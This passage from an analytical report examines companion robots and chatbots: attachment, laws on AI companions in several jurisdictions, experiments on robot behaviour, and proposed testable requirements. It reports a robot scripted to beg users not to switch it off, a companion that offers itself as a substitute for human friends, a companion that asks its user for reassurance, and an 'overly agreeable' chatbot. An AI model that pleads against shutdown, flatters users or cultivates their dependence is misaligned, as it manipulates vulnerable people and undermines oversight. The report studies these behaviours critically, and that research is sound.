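Chatbots can also make unwanted approaches, by sending messages first. But a phone's owner can silence it, while a robot on wheels may come into the bedroom. OpenAI's 2025 rules instructed models not to initiate "undue emotional familiarity", which would cover what a robot says when it approaches someone but not whether it may enter the room.

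A ban on robots approaching people unasked would go too far. Robbie, the wheeled robot in New Hampshire, is useful partly because it rolls out to remind Brian Marquis to drink water. Users could instead choose which rooms a robot may enter and when, and tell it to go away without giving a reason.

Other people in the home may never have agreed to live with the robot. Khan and Blagrove note that partners, relatives and care staff may have to cope with a user's dependence, and then the distress when the robot goes. A visiting grandchild might also become attached to a robot that her parents didn't choose. A talking speaker in a shared room could cause much the same trouble, so the trouble comes from sharing the room rather than from having limbs. Any duty to these people should cover such speakers too.

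Khan and Blagrove also fear that care homes could use evidence of residents' bonds with robots to justify employing fewer staff. They recommend reporting exactly what a robot did, such as reducing stress, so that nobody takes a "bond" as proof that the robot can replace a carer. The same caution would apply to a chatbot on a tablet.

### Repair and continuity

Attached users can lose a companion even if its maker follows every other rule. When the chatbot app Soulmate closed, some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping, according to research that Nguyen and colleagues cite. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people trying to recreate a model that OpenAI was withdrawing.

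Khan and Blagrove argue that such losses differ from most human ones because a company can shut down a companion for all its users at once, with no illness or gradual loss of contact to prepare them and no chance of meeting again. Other people may not take the grief seriously, so users hide it, and a company that asks how they are coping may get a falsely reassuring answer.

They conclude that companies should respond to an established dependency with continuity rather than prohibition. They want companies to give more notice the longer people have used a companion, and to preserve its character through updates. They say no regulation yet requires either. Continuity may increase attachment if people trust that the companion will last, but that would be a drawback only if attachment were harmful in itself.

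A company has to plan for failure while it still has money, because a bankrupt company can't pay for servers or answer letters. It could deposit the server software with another organisation before selling the first robot. Moxie's maker released software for running the robot without the company's servers only after announcing that it was closing. Robot makers can also build in an offline mode, which many chatbot companies can't do because they don't sell the hardware. Owners should be able to keep a copy of the robot's memories.

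Keeping a companion unchanged can conflict with keeping its user safe. Quiroz-Gutierrez calls GPT-4o "overly agreeable", and preserving it exactly would preserve that fault. Similarly, if a robot had learned to whine whenever its owner left, the manufacturer should stop the whining even if the owner felt that her companion had changed. The manufacturer could tell her beforehand and leave the robot's name, voice and memories alone. But withdrawing a companion abruptly might push some people towards home-made copies with fewer safeguards.

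Repairs raise the same issue on a smaller scale. Khan and Blagrove say that replacing a robot with another of the same model won't ease an attached owner's loss, because their shared history belongs to the original. This is too strong, since their own substitution probe allows for owners who would stay attached if the robot's memories were moved to a new body. A repair shop can't know in advance how an owner will feel, so it should ask before swapping anything. Returning the original may be expensive or impossible, but manufacturers could at least tell buyers how long parts will be available.

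### Is the body incidental?

Many duties proposed for chatbot companions apply unchanged to robots, so it may seem that users' attachment comes almost entirely from the language model rather than the body. Khan and Blagrove predict that a robot without touch affects the user's body in the same ways as a chatbot, which supports this view. So do the strong attachments people form to software.

*How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides some indirect evidence that much of the relationship may come from the user, whatever they are talking to. In the study, 110 users of AI companions were asked to chat once a week with a plain chatbot called Study Bot. By the third week, their perceptions of it had moved significantly closer to their perceptions of their own companions. But the study can't show that a robot's body makes no difference, because Study Bot and the companions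 were all software, and perceiving two chatbots similarly is different from being equally attached to them.

If users' attachment to a robot comes mainly from the model, the model's developer should bear most of the responsibility. The ban on undermining human relationships in OpenAI's 2025 rules would have applied to robots that used its models, because outside developers couldn't override it. But OpenAI acknowledged that its models did not yet fully follow the rules, and a robot maker could choose another company's model with looser ones.

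This view can't explain attachment to Roombas or robotic seals, which had no language model. It also leaves out movement, even for robots that talk. OpenAI has added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests, and it uses language models to grade the replies. The Decoder reported that ChatGPT's compliance in this area rose from 50% to 97% after an update in late 2025. A robot running the same model could do just as well on the test and still block the door.

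## What do laws and standards already require of robot makers?

Companion-chatbot laws in California, New York and China also cover many robots that hold conversations, but mostly not robotic pets that can't talk. Only the Chinese rules directly forbid companies from making users emotionally dependent, and none of these laws sets a measurable limit on attachment.

Suppose a county agency lends a tabletop robot to Walter, who is 84 and lives alone. The robot uses a language model that runs on its maker's servers. It remembers what Walter tells it, asks how he is feeling and chats with him about his late wife. New York State's Office for the Aging has already supplied residents with a similar robot, ElliQ. The maker's legal duties depend on where Walter lives.

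### Does a talking robot count as a chatbot?

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to companion chatbots. It defines these as AI systems that converse in natural language, respond in a human-like way, and can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. Walter's robot can do all of this.

The law exempts stand-alone devices only if they work as a speaker and voice-controlled assistant, don't sustain a relationship, and don't produce responses likely to stir the user's emotions. The exemption covers a smart speaker that sets timers, but not Walter's robot, because it remembers him and talks about his wife. A robot that remembers nothing but its owner's pill schedule would be a harder case. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out that companies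 may be unsure when repeated conversations count as a sustained relationship.

New York's law has no exemption for devices. AGORA's copy of the statute, *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025), defines an AI companion as a system that simulates a human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The definition took effect on 5 November 2025, according to the New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*.

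The law covers only systems that do all three, so the maker of Walter's robot might avoid it by removing the robot's questions about his feelings. Walter could grow just as fond of a robot that remembered him and talked about his wife, but this law would no longer require the maker to prepare for the possibility that he mentions suicide.

China's Interim Measures, which took effect on 15 July 2026, apply to services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026). They don't exempt devices. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), by lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, concludes that a companion robot may have to comply with these measures and separate standards for robots, and undergo an ethics review. The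 lawyers think a body mainly adds risks of injury and intrusion on privacy, while text or voice alone can invite stronger emotional projection.

The European Union's AI Act has the broadest definition. It covers machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments, so a system doesn't need to talk to be covered. A robotic cat with fixed responses might still not be covered, because it doesn't infer how to respond.

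The other three laws don't cover that cat either, because it doesn't converse or imitate a person. They would not protect a woman with dementia who stays at home to keep her robotic cat company.

### What the maker must do for Walter

The table compares the main duties that would apply to Walter's robot in each place.

| Duty | California | New York | China | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell Walter he is dealing with a machine | Only if a reasonable person would take it for a human | Yes, at most once a day at the start, and every three hours of continuing use | Yes | Yes, unless this is obvious |
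| Respond to signs of suicidal thoughts | Yes | Yes | Yes, and alert his emergency contact if his life is at risk | No specific duty |
| Avoid making him dependent | No | No | Yes | Only where manipulation or exploitation causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm |
| Warn him if he seems dependent | No | No | Yes | No |
| Stop when he asks to end the session | No | No | Yes | No |
| Give notice before ending the service | No | No | Yes, if possible | No |
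| Who enforces the rules | Injured users, through the courts | The attorney general, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day | The internet regulator and other agencies, with fines of up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) | National authorities, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for the most serious breaches |

In California and the EU, the maker could argue that nobody would mistake a plastic robot on a kitchen table for a person. Walter might then hear no reminder. In New York, the robot would remind him every day he used it, but only that he was not communicating with a human. None of these laws specifically requires the maker to tell him that the robot doesn't care about him.

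The timed reminders are also a poor fit for robots. New York requires one every three hours of continuing use, and California does the same for users the company knows are minors. China requires a reminder about time spent after every two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins describes this as a duty to users who show signs of dependence, but it applies to everyone in a Japanese translation of the measures by the law firm City-Yuwa.

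None of the three laws defines when one session ends and the next begins. Walter could talk to his robot for ten minutes at a time, twenty times a day, and perhaps never hear a reminder. A session is harder to define for a robot that listens in his kitchen all day than for an app he opens and closes.

It may also be unclear who is responsible for the robot. New York's duties fall on "operators", and the definition lists individuals, associations and businesses but not public agencies. The maker of Walter's robot would still count as an operator because it runs the servers. If the county bought the robots and ran the software itself, the maker and the county could each argue that they were not operators. The EU AI Act avoids this problem by expressly covering public authorities that provide or use AI systems.

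### Rules against dependence

China's measures forbid companies to pander to users so much that the users become emotionally dependent or addicted, or to aim to replace users' social lives. Companies must be able to warn users about excessive dependence. When a user asks to leave, the service must let them go without prolonging the conversation, so a robot couldn't plead with them to stay.

The English versions differ on how far the ban on dependence goes. Latham & Watkins describe a company that induces dependence "and" damages the user's real relationships. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), which appeared on a Chinese government website, has "or". If Walter relied heavily on the robot but still had lunch with his daughter every Sunday, the maker might break the rule with "or" but not with "and".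 The Chinese wording that 段 and colleagues give has only a comma there, so it could be read either way.

The measures do not define excessive dependence or set a threshold for it, so each company must decide when to warn someone. More detail may follow, as Economic Information Daily reports that Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute has called for supporting standards.

Attachment itself remains lawful under China's measures, which encourage companies to expand companionship services for older people as long as they give users guidance on healthy use and display clear safety warnings. The first draft, which Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* describes, would have barred services from simulating an older user's relatives, but the final version keeps such a ban only for minors. A doll that plays a grandchild, as the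 Korean robot Hyodol does, could therefore still keep an older person company in China.

段 and colleagues expect disclosure to make emotional dependence much less likely, because users will know they are dealing with a machine. They offer no evidence for this, and some Roomba owners grew attached to their Roombas even though they knew they were machines.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques, and those that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

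If Walter's robot begged him not to visit his daughter and he missed one lunch, the harm would probably be too small for a regulator to act on. If it did so every week until he hardly saw anyone, the regulator would have a much stronger case, but would still have to show that the robot's pleading, rather than his bad hip, had kept him at home.

Khan and Blagrove note that there is no standard test for breaches of the ban on exploiting vulnerability. The benchmark they propose is evidence that a vulnerable user's body has come to depend on the robot. Such evidence would help show that losing the robot could hurt Walter, but not that the robot had exploited his age or changed his behaviour.

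段 and colleagues report that some members of the European Parliament want to classify AI companions as "high-risk", which would subject them to more of the AI Act's requirements.

### Robots for children

California has gone much further with toys. On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law that bans the manufacture and sale of toys containing a companion chatbot until 1 January 2031. *SB 867* (GovBuddy, 2026) defines a toy as a physical product designed, marketed or manufactured for play by children under 16. It repeats the device exemption from SB 243 word for word, so a talking bear that remembers a child's secrets would not be exempt.

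*When a toy becomes a friend* (Belsky, 2026) described the ban as a coming pause in early December. The office of Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the bill, presented it as a four-year moratorium to give lawmakers time to update the rules. The ban is a precaution that didn't require lawmakers to decide how much attachment is too much.

This law would probably make it illegal to sell a children's robot like Moxie, though its maker might argue that it was an educational device and not a toy. Families could keep a talking toy they already owned, but the law wouldn't require the maker to keep its servers running. Walter's robot wouldn't become a toy just because his grandson played with it.

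On the same day, Newsom signed another law that limits how long minors may talk to chatbots. If a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, its operator must alert the parents, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026).

China bans virtual relatives and partners for children. It allows them some other companion services, but requires a guardian's consent for users under 14. The EU adopted a toy safety regulation in 2025 that will require manufacturers to consider children's mental health as well as their physical safety, but it does not apply until August 2030.

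### Voluntary standards

Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) helped convene a group, including Joanna Bryson, that drew up five principles of robotics in 2010. The fourth is that robots "should not be designed in a deceptive way to exploit vulnerable users" and that their machine nature should be transparent. The accompanying commentary allows a robot to give an impression of intelligence as long as people can find out what it is. This principle would allow Walter's robot to be charming but not to feign loneliness to sell him a subscription.

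BS 8611, a British guide first published in 2016, recommends that designers check for ethical hazards just as they check for sharp edges or faulty wiring. These hazards include deception, anthropomorphism and addiction to robots. The maker of Walter's robot would have to consider how likely Walter was to become over-reliant on it and how to reduce that risk. The guide lets the maker decide how much risk is acceptable.

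IEEE 7014, published in 2024, deals with systems that detect, respond to or simulate emotions, such as a robot that asks Walter how he feels and answers sympathetically. Like BS 8611, it guides how a company makes ethical decisions but sets no limit on how attached users may become.

The safety standard ISO 13482 would protect Walter less. Its 2014 edition covers three kinds of personal care robot: mobile servants, machines that physically assist a person's movements, and machines that carry people. A tabletop robot fits none of these well. The standard also deals mainly with physical hazards such as collisions. If Walter's robot had wheels, the standard could help prevent it from knocking him over in the doorway, but it would not keep the robot from asking him to stay at home.

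These documents don't bind the maker by themselves, but the county could make them binding through its contract. That may be the quickest way to protect Walter in a state whose law doesn't address dependence.

### No limit on attachment and few duties at the end

The only relevant numbers in the companion laws are hours of use, ages, user counts and penalties. A regulator can check whether a robot gave a reminder on time, but the laws set no limit on how attached or dependent a user may become. SB 243 requires companies to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" and, from July 2027, to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. It does not require them to measure or report dependence.

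Even fewer rules cover what happens when a service ends. Khan and Blagrove point out that no regulation requires a company to give notice in proportion to how long someone has used a companion, or to keep a discontinued one running. They contrast this with medical devices, whose makers have strict duties when they withdraw a product that patients depend on.

China's measures partly fill the gap by requiring a company to tell users in advance that it is ending a service. But they set no minimum notice period, and they don't require more notice for people who have owned a robot longer. A company that can't give advance notice need only publish an announcement promptly. Moxie's maker, which gave families only days' warning, might well have met that standard.

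China's measures let users copy their conversation history. Khan and Blagrove argue that a similar right in Article 20 of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, could soften the loss when a user changes supplier, because it lets people move their data from one company to another. The right covers data a person has provided, so it might not extend to a personality the robot developed from their conversations.

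The GDPR right also does not apply when an organisation needs to process the data for a public task. If Walter lived in Europe and his local council lent him the robot as part of its care duties, he might not be able to demand a portable copy of the conversations about his wife. The council could promise him a copy in the loan agreement and require the maker to give several months' notice before switching off the servers.

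## Which robot behaviours have been shown to weaken attachment?

In one experiment, children felt less close to a robot that told them it was a machine without a human mind. The children met it only once, so the result is about first impressions, not lasting attachment. For adults, the best evidence comes from a chatbot trial, in which people were less sad at the end of conversations if the chatbot did less to build a relationship.

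The table lists the main behaviours that researchers have varied.

| Behaviour | Tested on | Effect on the tie | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| An adult explains that the robot has no feelings | Robot, with children | No clear change in closeness | Less trust |
| The robot explains its own limits | Robot, with children | Less closeness | Less trust |
| Children can see that a person controls the robot | Robot, with children | No clear change in closeness | Robot seems less human-like |
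| The robot shares facts about itself instead of personal feelings | Robot, with children | No clear change in closeness | Robot seems better at understanding feelings |
| The robot shows less emotion | Robot, with older adults | No clear change in attachment | Few clear differences |
| The robot talks only about the task | Robot, with students | Less liking (attachment not measured) | Slightly less stress after switching it off |
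| The companion seeks a relationship less | Chatbot only | Less sadness at parting | Less engaging, but just as helpful |
| The companion can't use earlier conversations | Chatbot only | Little change | Seems slightly less like a friend |

### Telling children that a robot has no feelings

In *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities* (2020), Van Straten, Peter and colleagues tested 144 children aged eight and nine at Dutch primary schools. Each child spent about 12 minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot that chatted, told a story, danced and mimed sports for the child to guess. An assistant controlled the robot remotely.

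Nao said the same things to every child, while an experimenter sat beside them and interrupted 14 times. With half of the children, she explained what Nao lacked. After Nao asked for a child's favourite colour, for example, she said, "Robots are machines, and machines don't like or dislike anything." She also told these children that Nao felt nothing, didn't care about losing and couldn't really play with anyone. With the other half, she made equally long remarks about subjects such as colours, football and fairy tales.

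The children then rated statements such as "Nao is a friend" from 1 to 5. The table shows the average scores and the share of the variation between children that the explanations accounted for.

| Measure | With explanations | Without | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nao is alive | 1.79 | 2.95 | 32% |
| Nao is human-like | 2.22 | 3.53 | 54% |
| Nao is similar to me | 1.89 | 2.74 | 26% |
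| It felt like being with a person | 3.46 | 3.78 | 3% |
| Trust | 3.89 | 4.33 | 8% |
| Closeness | 3.75 | 3.89 | 1% (not significant) |

The explanations greatly changed what children believed about the robot but had little effect on how close they felt to it. Van Straten and colleagues point out that children of this age also feel close to animals, television characters and imaginary companions, so they may not need to think of a robot as human or alive to call it a friend.

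Trust here meant believing that Nao was kind and honest. This trust stayed fairly high even among children who heard the explanations, though some of them may have trusted Nao less because they thought it had hidden what the experimenter told them.

A current robot would need a different script. The experimenter invited children to answer "pizza" to one of Nao's questions, and showed them that it could respond only to "fries" or "pancakes". She also turned Nao to face the wrong way and pointed out that it kept talking. A robot running on a language model could probably respond sensibly to "pizza". Its maker could still truthfully say that it lacks a human mind, but children might find this harder to believe if the robot didn't make such obvious mistakes.

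The experimenter also told children that they wouldn't notice if somebody swapped Nao for another robot of the same kind. This discouraged selectivity, perhaps unintentionally. To test whether it worked, the researchers could have offered each child a choice between the familiar Nao and an identical one, though 12 minutes is probably too short for a child to form much of a preference.

### Why did closeness fall in only one experiment?

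The same research group ran two more experiments. In *The wizard and I* (2022), 168 children aged seven to ten met Nao once. The researchers varied whether the children knew that a person was controlling the robot, and whether the robot described itself. Knowing about the operator made Nao seem less independent and less human-like to the children, and the self-description made it seem less similar to them. Neither changed how close they felt to Nao or how much they trusted it.

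In *Transparent robots* (2023), 276 children aged eight to ten met a robot that either told them it was a machine without human psychological capacities or left this out. The children who were told this felt less close to the robot and trusted it less.

Sample size may explain the different results. In the 2020 experiment, closeness was 0.14 points lower among children who heard the explanations, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.4 points to a rise of 0.1, so the experiment may have missed a modest effect. But even an experiment with 276 children would miss a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation more often than not, so sample size may not be the whole explanation.

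The speaker also changed, from an adult to the robot itself. In 2020, van Straten and colleagues had an adult give the explanations because they thought children would find her more credible. They also worried that a robot describing its own limits would seem self-aware, which would undermine the message. The later result suggests that this worry wasn't a serious problem. Perhaps a child can enjoy a robot's company while an adult describes its limits, but finds the same message harder to ignore when it is part of the robot's own conversation.

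What the robot says probably matters too, since its self-description in the 2022 experiment did not reduce closeness. To weaken attachment, a robot may have to deny having feelings or a human mind, not just give facts about itself. To separate the effect of the speaker from the effect of the words, researchers could randomly assign either an adult or the robot to say the same sentences.

*Transparent robots* also reports that the robot's statements made it seem less human-like to children, and that this mediated the falls in closeness and trust. The robot seemed less similar to the children too, which helped explain the fall in closeness but not in trust.

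In the 2020 experiment, the adult's explanations made Nao seem far less human-like, but closeness barely changed. If anthropomorphism were the main cause of closeness, closeness should have fallen more. Like other mediation results, the 2023 finding is suggestive but not proof.

When van Straten finished her doctorate, she said in a University of Amsterdam article that children may see robots as potential friends whatever they know about the machines' limits. She took this to mean that robots might help children without deceiving them. That may still be true, but the later 2023 result suggests that children may feel somewhat less close to a robot when the robot itself is honest about its limits. She also suggested that a more mechanical-looking robot might have a different effect from a cute, human-like one.

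### Does a robot that shows less emotion weaken attachment?

*Designing Ethical Social Robots* (Van Maris, Zook and colleagues, 2020) studied older adults at two British retirement villages. Each met the humanoid robot Pepper eight times over four weeks, for five to eight minutes at a time, and heard about the seven wonders of the ancient and modern worlds. The analysis covers 14 people aged 61 to 90.

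Ten of the 14 participants met an emotional Pepper for four sessions and a neutral one for the other four, in varying order. When the subject was happy, the emotional version spoke faster and at a higher pitch, raised its head and made larger arm movements. When the subject was sad, it did the opposite. The other four participants met only the neutral version.

Participants rated nine statements about attachment, adapted from a questionnaire on people's attachment to objects. The ten people who met both the neutral and the emotional version were not significantly more attached after the emotional one (p = 0.55). Average attachment also did not change significantly over time (p = 0.61). Two of those ten people scored high throughout, averaging about 4 out of 5.

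The study had so few participants that it could have detected only a very large effect of emotional display. It first measured attachment after the fourth session, so it would have missed any earlier increase. The emotional display was deliberately mild, and a lecture about the Statue of Zeus gives people little reason to bond with a robot. Thirteen of the participants had partners and said they weren't lonely, so the results may not apply to the isolated people many companion robots are designed for.

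Some participants' interview answers also didn't match their questionnaire scores. Four participants said they would miss Pepper, but two of them had low attachment scores. Van Maris and colleagues suggest that they may have expected to miss the whole social occasion. Three people thought Pepper's emotions were deceptive, and two of them were highly attached to it. All three found the deception acceptable because they thought a more machine-like Pepper would be unpleasant.

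In *The Emotional Dilemma* (2023), people played a trust game with either an emotional or a non-emotional robot. The emotional robot aroused stronger feelings but also made people more anxious and less cooperative. Making a robot less emotional might therefore make some people more comfortable with it, and they could then grow fonder of it.

### Talking less like a friend

Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, changed several parts of a robot's conversation at once. In the laboratory, 85 young adults, nearly all of them students, worked with a Nao robot to plan a week and then answered its questions, which took about ten minutes. The social version told jokes, shared made-up experiences and said it was looking forward to carrying on. If someone chose pizza over pasta, it claimed it had once eaten a pizza as big as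 itself. The functional version noted the answer and moved on.

The experimenter then told participants that they could switch Nao off if they liked. Nao begged half of them not to and said it was scared. Of the 43 people who heard the plea, 13 left Nao on, compared with one of the 42 who didn't hear it.

People liked the functional robot less, and those who liked it less felt less stressed after the switch-off. This indirect effect was only about 0.08 points on a scale from 1 to 4. It suggests that a functional robot might be easier to part with, but the evidence is weak because participants had no time to become attached and were about to go home anyway.

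The functional style also didn't weaken the plea's effect. Among people who switched off the pleading robot, those who had met the functional version hesitated for an average of 14 seconds, compared with 6 for the social version. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the sudden emotion clashed with people's impression of the robot as a machine. So a manufacturer that makes a robot's conversation less personal should also remove any pleas, which is probably the more important change.

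Researchers have also tested the effect of self-disclosure alone, where a robot shares personal feelings or weaknesses. *On sharing and caring* (van Straten, Peter and colleagues, 2022) studied 293 children aged seven to ten who met the robot Nao in a science museum. The robot either disclosed personal information or gave facts about itself. Children were about equally likely to see it as a potential friend in both cases. Oddly, they thought the robot that disclosed more was worse at understanding their feelings.

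Van Straten and colleagues cite an experiment by Martelaro and colleagues in which high-school students felt closer to a robot that gradually revealed worry, stress and loneliness than to one that gave only facts. They also trusted it more. Teenagers might therefore feel less close to a robot that never claims to be lonely, even if this makes little difference to younger children.

In the museum experiment, children also trusted Nao more when it asked them questions, but the questions made no difference to whether they saw it as a potential friend. If a manufacturer stopped its robot from asking about the user's day, users might trust the robot somewhat less without being less likely to become attached to it.

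Making a robot less responsive would also be risky. The review *Child–Robot Relationship Formation* found that responsiveness was associated with both closeness and trust. A slow or inattentive robot might inspire less attachment, but it would also be worse at almost any job.

### A colder chatbot

The largest trial of less friendly behaviour used a text chatbot rather than a robot. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of the chatbot. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

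The researchers adjusted the language model's internal activity to vary how strongly it sought a relationship with the user. At one extreme, the chatbot joked, simulated emotions, claimed to have had life experiences and showed a personal interest in the user. At the other, it was cold and formal. The table compares the versions that sought a relationship with those that avoided one.

| Outcome, from 0 to 100 | Difference when the chatbot avoided a relationship |
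|---|---|
| Sadness when conversations ended | −6.0 |
| Feeling understood | −10.3 |
| Reliance on the chatbot | −2.7 |
| How engaging it was | −7.4 |
| How likeable it was | −5.4 |
| How helpful it was | −0.2 (not significant) |

People who used the less friendly versions missed out on little lasting benefit. The friendlier versions were 11 points more engaging in the first session but only 4 points more by the twentieth. They also lifted people's mood slightly more after each conversation, but had no detectable benefit for emotional health, loneliness or social connection over the month. The participants were a cross-section of the British public, so a warm companion might still help people who are very lonely.

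Attachment was highest with a moderately relationship-seeking chatbot and lower with the most effusive one. Toning down an effusive companion could therefore make people more attached to it, so a company that did this would have to measure the effect on attachment.

The topic of conversation affected reliance more than the chatbot's manner did. People assigned to discuss emotional topics relied on it 8.6 points more than those assigned to discuss British politics. But steering people away from personal subjects may not reliably limit reliance, since results from the MIT and OpenAI trial of ChatGPT suggested the opposite for heavier users.

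Kirk and colleagues gave only some versions of the chatbot access to earlier conversations, and most measures of attachment barely differed between versions. Erasing a robot's memories to discourage attachment would therefore remove a useful feature for a doubtful benefit. But four weeks may be too short to settle this, since a robot that remembers several years of family news might be harder to replace.

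A manufacturer could make a talking robot's language model more formal in the same way. But people might react differently to formal speech from a soft, furry body that still leans into their hand. Researchers could test this by varying the robot's speech and movements separately.

### Do older people want a machine that seems human?

Limits on human-like behaviour would be easier to defend if users preferred machines without it. The headline of an Asian Scientist article, *Older Adults Prefer AI Companions That Don’t Pretend To Be Human* (2026), suggests that older people do. In the study it covers, published in *Innovation in Aging*, 140 people in Singapore aged 60 to 89 talked once to Ami Chat, a chatbot with the cartoon face of a friendly Singaporean woman.

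The researchers asked people how human-like Ami Chat seemed and whether they intended to use such a chatbot, but didn't have them compare more and less human-like versions. Asia Research News' *Chatbot companions win over older adults by being genuine rather than 'human'* reports that people who found it more human-like were less keen to use it, once the researchers accounted for how close the conversation had felt. Asian Scientist leaves out the adjustment for closeness.

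A smaller study by the same team, *Older Adults’ Attitude Towards and Intent to Use of AI-Powered Conversational Agents* (Sou, Lau and colleagues, 2025), found a similar link among 32 people. By contrast, *Why should I use social chatbots?* found that human-like names and looks made people slightly more willing to use a chatbot, although the effect was no longer significant after adjusting for age and gender.

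The Singapore study measured whether people wanted to use a chatbot, not whether they were attached to it, so it doesn't show that a less human-like companion would weaken attachment. It does suggest that a chatbot that says it is a machine doesn't necessarily put older people off. People were also keener to use Ami Chat when the conversation felt close and genuine, so a companion could be openly artificial and still encourage attachment.

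### Names, sharing, time limits and goodbyes

Designers could also try leaving a robot unnamed, having people share it, limiting their time with it, referring them to other people or preparing them for its departure. None of the robot experiments above varied any of these, but other studies give some idea of what effects they might have.

If designers don't give a robot a personal name, owners can easily name it themselves, as many Roomba users did. The chatbot study that varied names also changed the chatbot's appearance, so we can't tell what effect the name had by itself.

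**Shared use.** Sharing a robot might make people less attached to it, because nobody has it to themselves, but Connor's bomb-disposal team still grew fond of Danielle, the robot they shared. Sharing could also cause conflict, since some care-home residents became jealous when others used a robotic pet.

**Time limits.** Van Maris's participants spent about an hour with Pepper in total, and two still became highly attached. Kirk and colleagues found that people were about twice as likely to say an optional goodbye after a month of conversations as after one, so attachment may grow with use, but they didn't randomly assign people to one or the other. A short daily limit might slow attachment without preventing it, and it would cut off people who find the conversations helpful.

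A robot that suggests calling a friend may not increase its user's contact with other people. BOCCO emo didn't clearly do so, even though it passed on messages from relatives. Designers should therefore count the calls and visits that follow a robot's suggestions, rather than the suggestions themselves.

**Prepared goodbyes.** Van Maris and colleagues gave every participant a contact for seeing Pepper again and a photograph of themselves with the robot. Because everyone received both, the study can't show whether these measures helped. Khan and Blagrove argue that researchers who study bonds with robots should build such exit procedures into their studies from the start. Researchers who also varied the procedure could learn which kind of ending works best.

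At the end of the month-long chatbot trial, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye. Of those who did so with the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other four versions. A manufacturer that makes its robot less emotional could still give it a warm farewell.

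## How could a limit on attachment be specified and tested?

Engineers can test a limit on attachment only if it specifies what a robot must and must not do in particular situations. They can then stage those situations and check whether the robot behaves as required. A trial in people's homes can show whether users become less dependent on the robot and still get the company they wanted.

Robot makers often don't test for attachment or dependence. *Multimodal-Language-Model-Driven Interaction and Companionship for Service Robots in Elderly-Care Facilities* (2026) describes a robot for elderly people, but the ten people who rated it in the user study were aged 20 to 30. They rated it for trust, ease of use and natural interaction, but not for dependence.

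### From a wish to a requirement

A standard that only required robots to discourage attachment would be too vague to apply consistently, because it wouldn't specify any behaviour or how much attachment is too much. One inspector might fail a widower's tabletop robot because it chats about his late wife, while another might pass it because it mentions every morning that it is a machine. A robot that ignored its owner would also meet the standard.

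A testable requirement needs a trigger (the situation in which it applies), an action the robot must take, and an action it must not take. It also needs an exception for cases where following the rule would do harm, and a measure for deciding whether the robot passed. The table shows three such requirements for a wheeled version of Walter's robot. The numbers are only examples.

| Part | Walter says goodnight | Walter says the robot is his only friend | The service is about to end |
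|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | He says goodnight, or plainly starts to leave | He says he has no other friends, or nobody else to talk to | The maker decides to end the service, or has less than six months' money to run it |
| Action | Say one short goodbye, stop talking and clear his path within five seconds | Answer kindly, then offer once to help him reach a person or group he has mentioned | Tell him and a person he has chosen the closing date, in writing and aloud, at least three months ahead; offer a copy of its memories and an offline mode |
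| Forbidden action | Ask a new question, hint at something left to tell, whimper, follow him or hold on to him | Offer itself in place of people, promise to be there always, or criticise his family | Beg, describe the closure as its death, or use the news to sell him something |
| Exception | One warning about a danger, such as a lit stove | Don't suggest anyone he says has hurt him; if he mentions suicide, follow the crisis procedure | Switch off a dangerous function at once, and explain why |
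| Measure | No forbidden action in 300 staged goodnights | Two trained raters find no forbidden action in 300 staged conversations, and the required offer in at least 95% | Dated notices, and a rehearsal before sale in which testers cut off the servers |

The goodnight rule still lets the robot say something warm, such as "Sleep well, Walter." If 300 staged goodnights produce no forbidden action, testers can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 1%, at least for goodnights like the ones they staged. They should also check how often the robot uses the exception, because a maker could replace "one more thing" with a nightly warning about the stove.

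Raters need finer judgement to apply the rule about friendship. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), an interview study of AI companion users, describes a woman who asked her companion whether she would die alone with her cats. It told her she would meet many people, "and you have me." She remembered thinking that the companion was right. The reply encourages her to expect other friends but also offers the companion as a substitute for them, so two raters could easily score it differently. It fails under the rule in the table, while "I'm glad to talk tonight" passes. The rule is strict, and some users may find the permitted answer a little cool.

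The three rules won't cover every case. Another user in the same study said good morning to her companion and told it she loved it, and the companion kept asking whether she really did. She wasn't leaving or complaining of loneliness, so none of the triggers applies. A maker would also need to require that the robot never ask its owner for reassurance.

The rule about closure applies more to the company than to the robot. Testers can't wait for a bankruptcy to check it, but they can disconnect a robot from its servers before it goes on sale and see what still works. They can also ask for proof that the company has set aside money for the notice period. Khan and Blagrove want notice to lengthen with use, so a regulator might add a month for each year that a user like Walter has had the robot.

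### What should the limit reduce?

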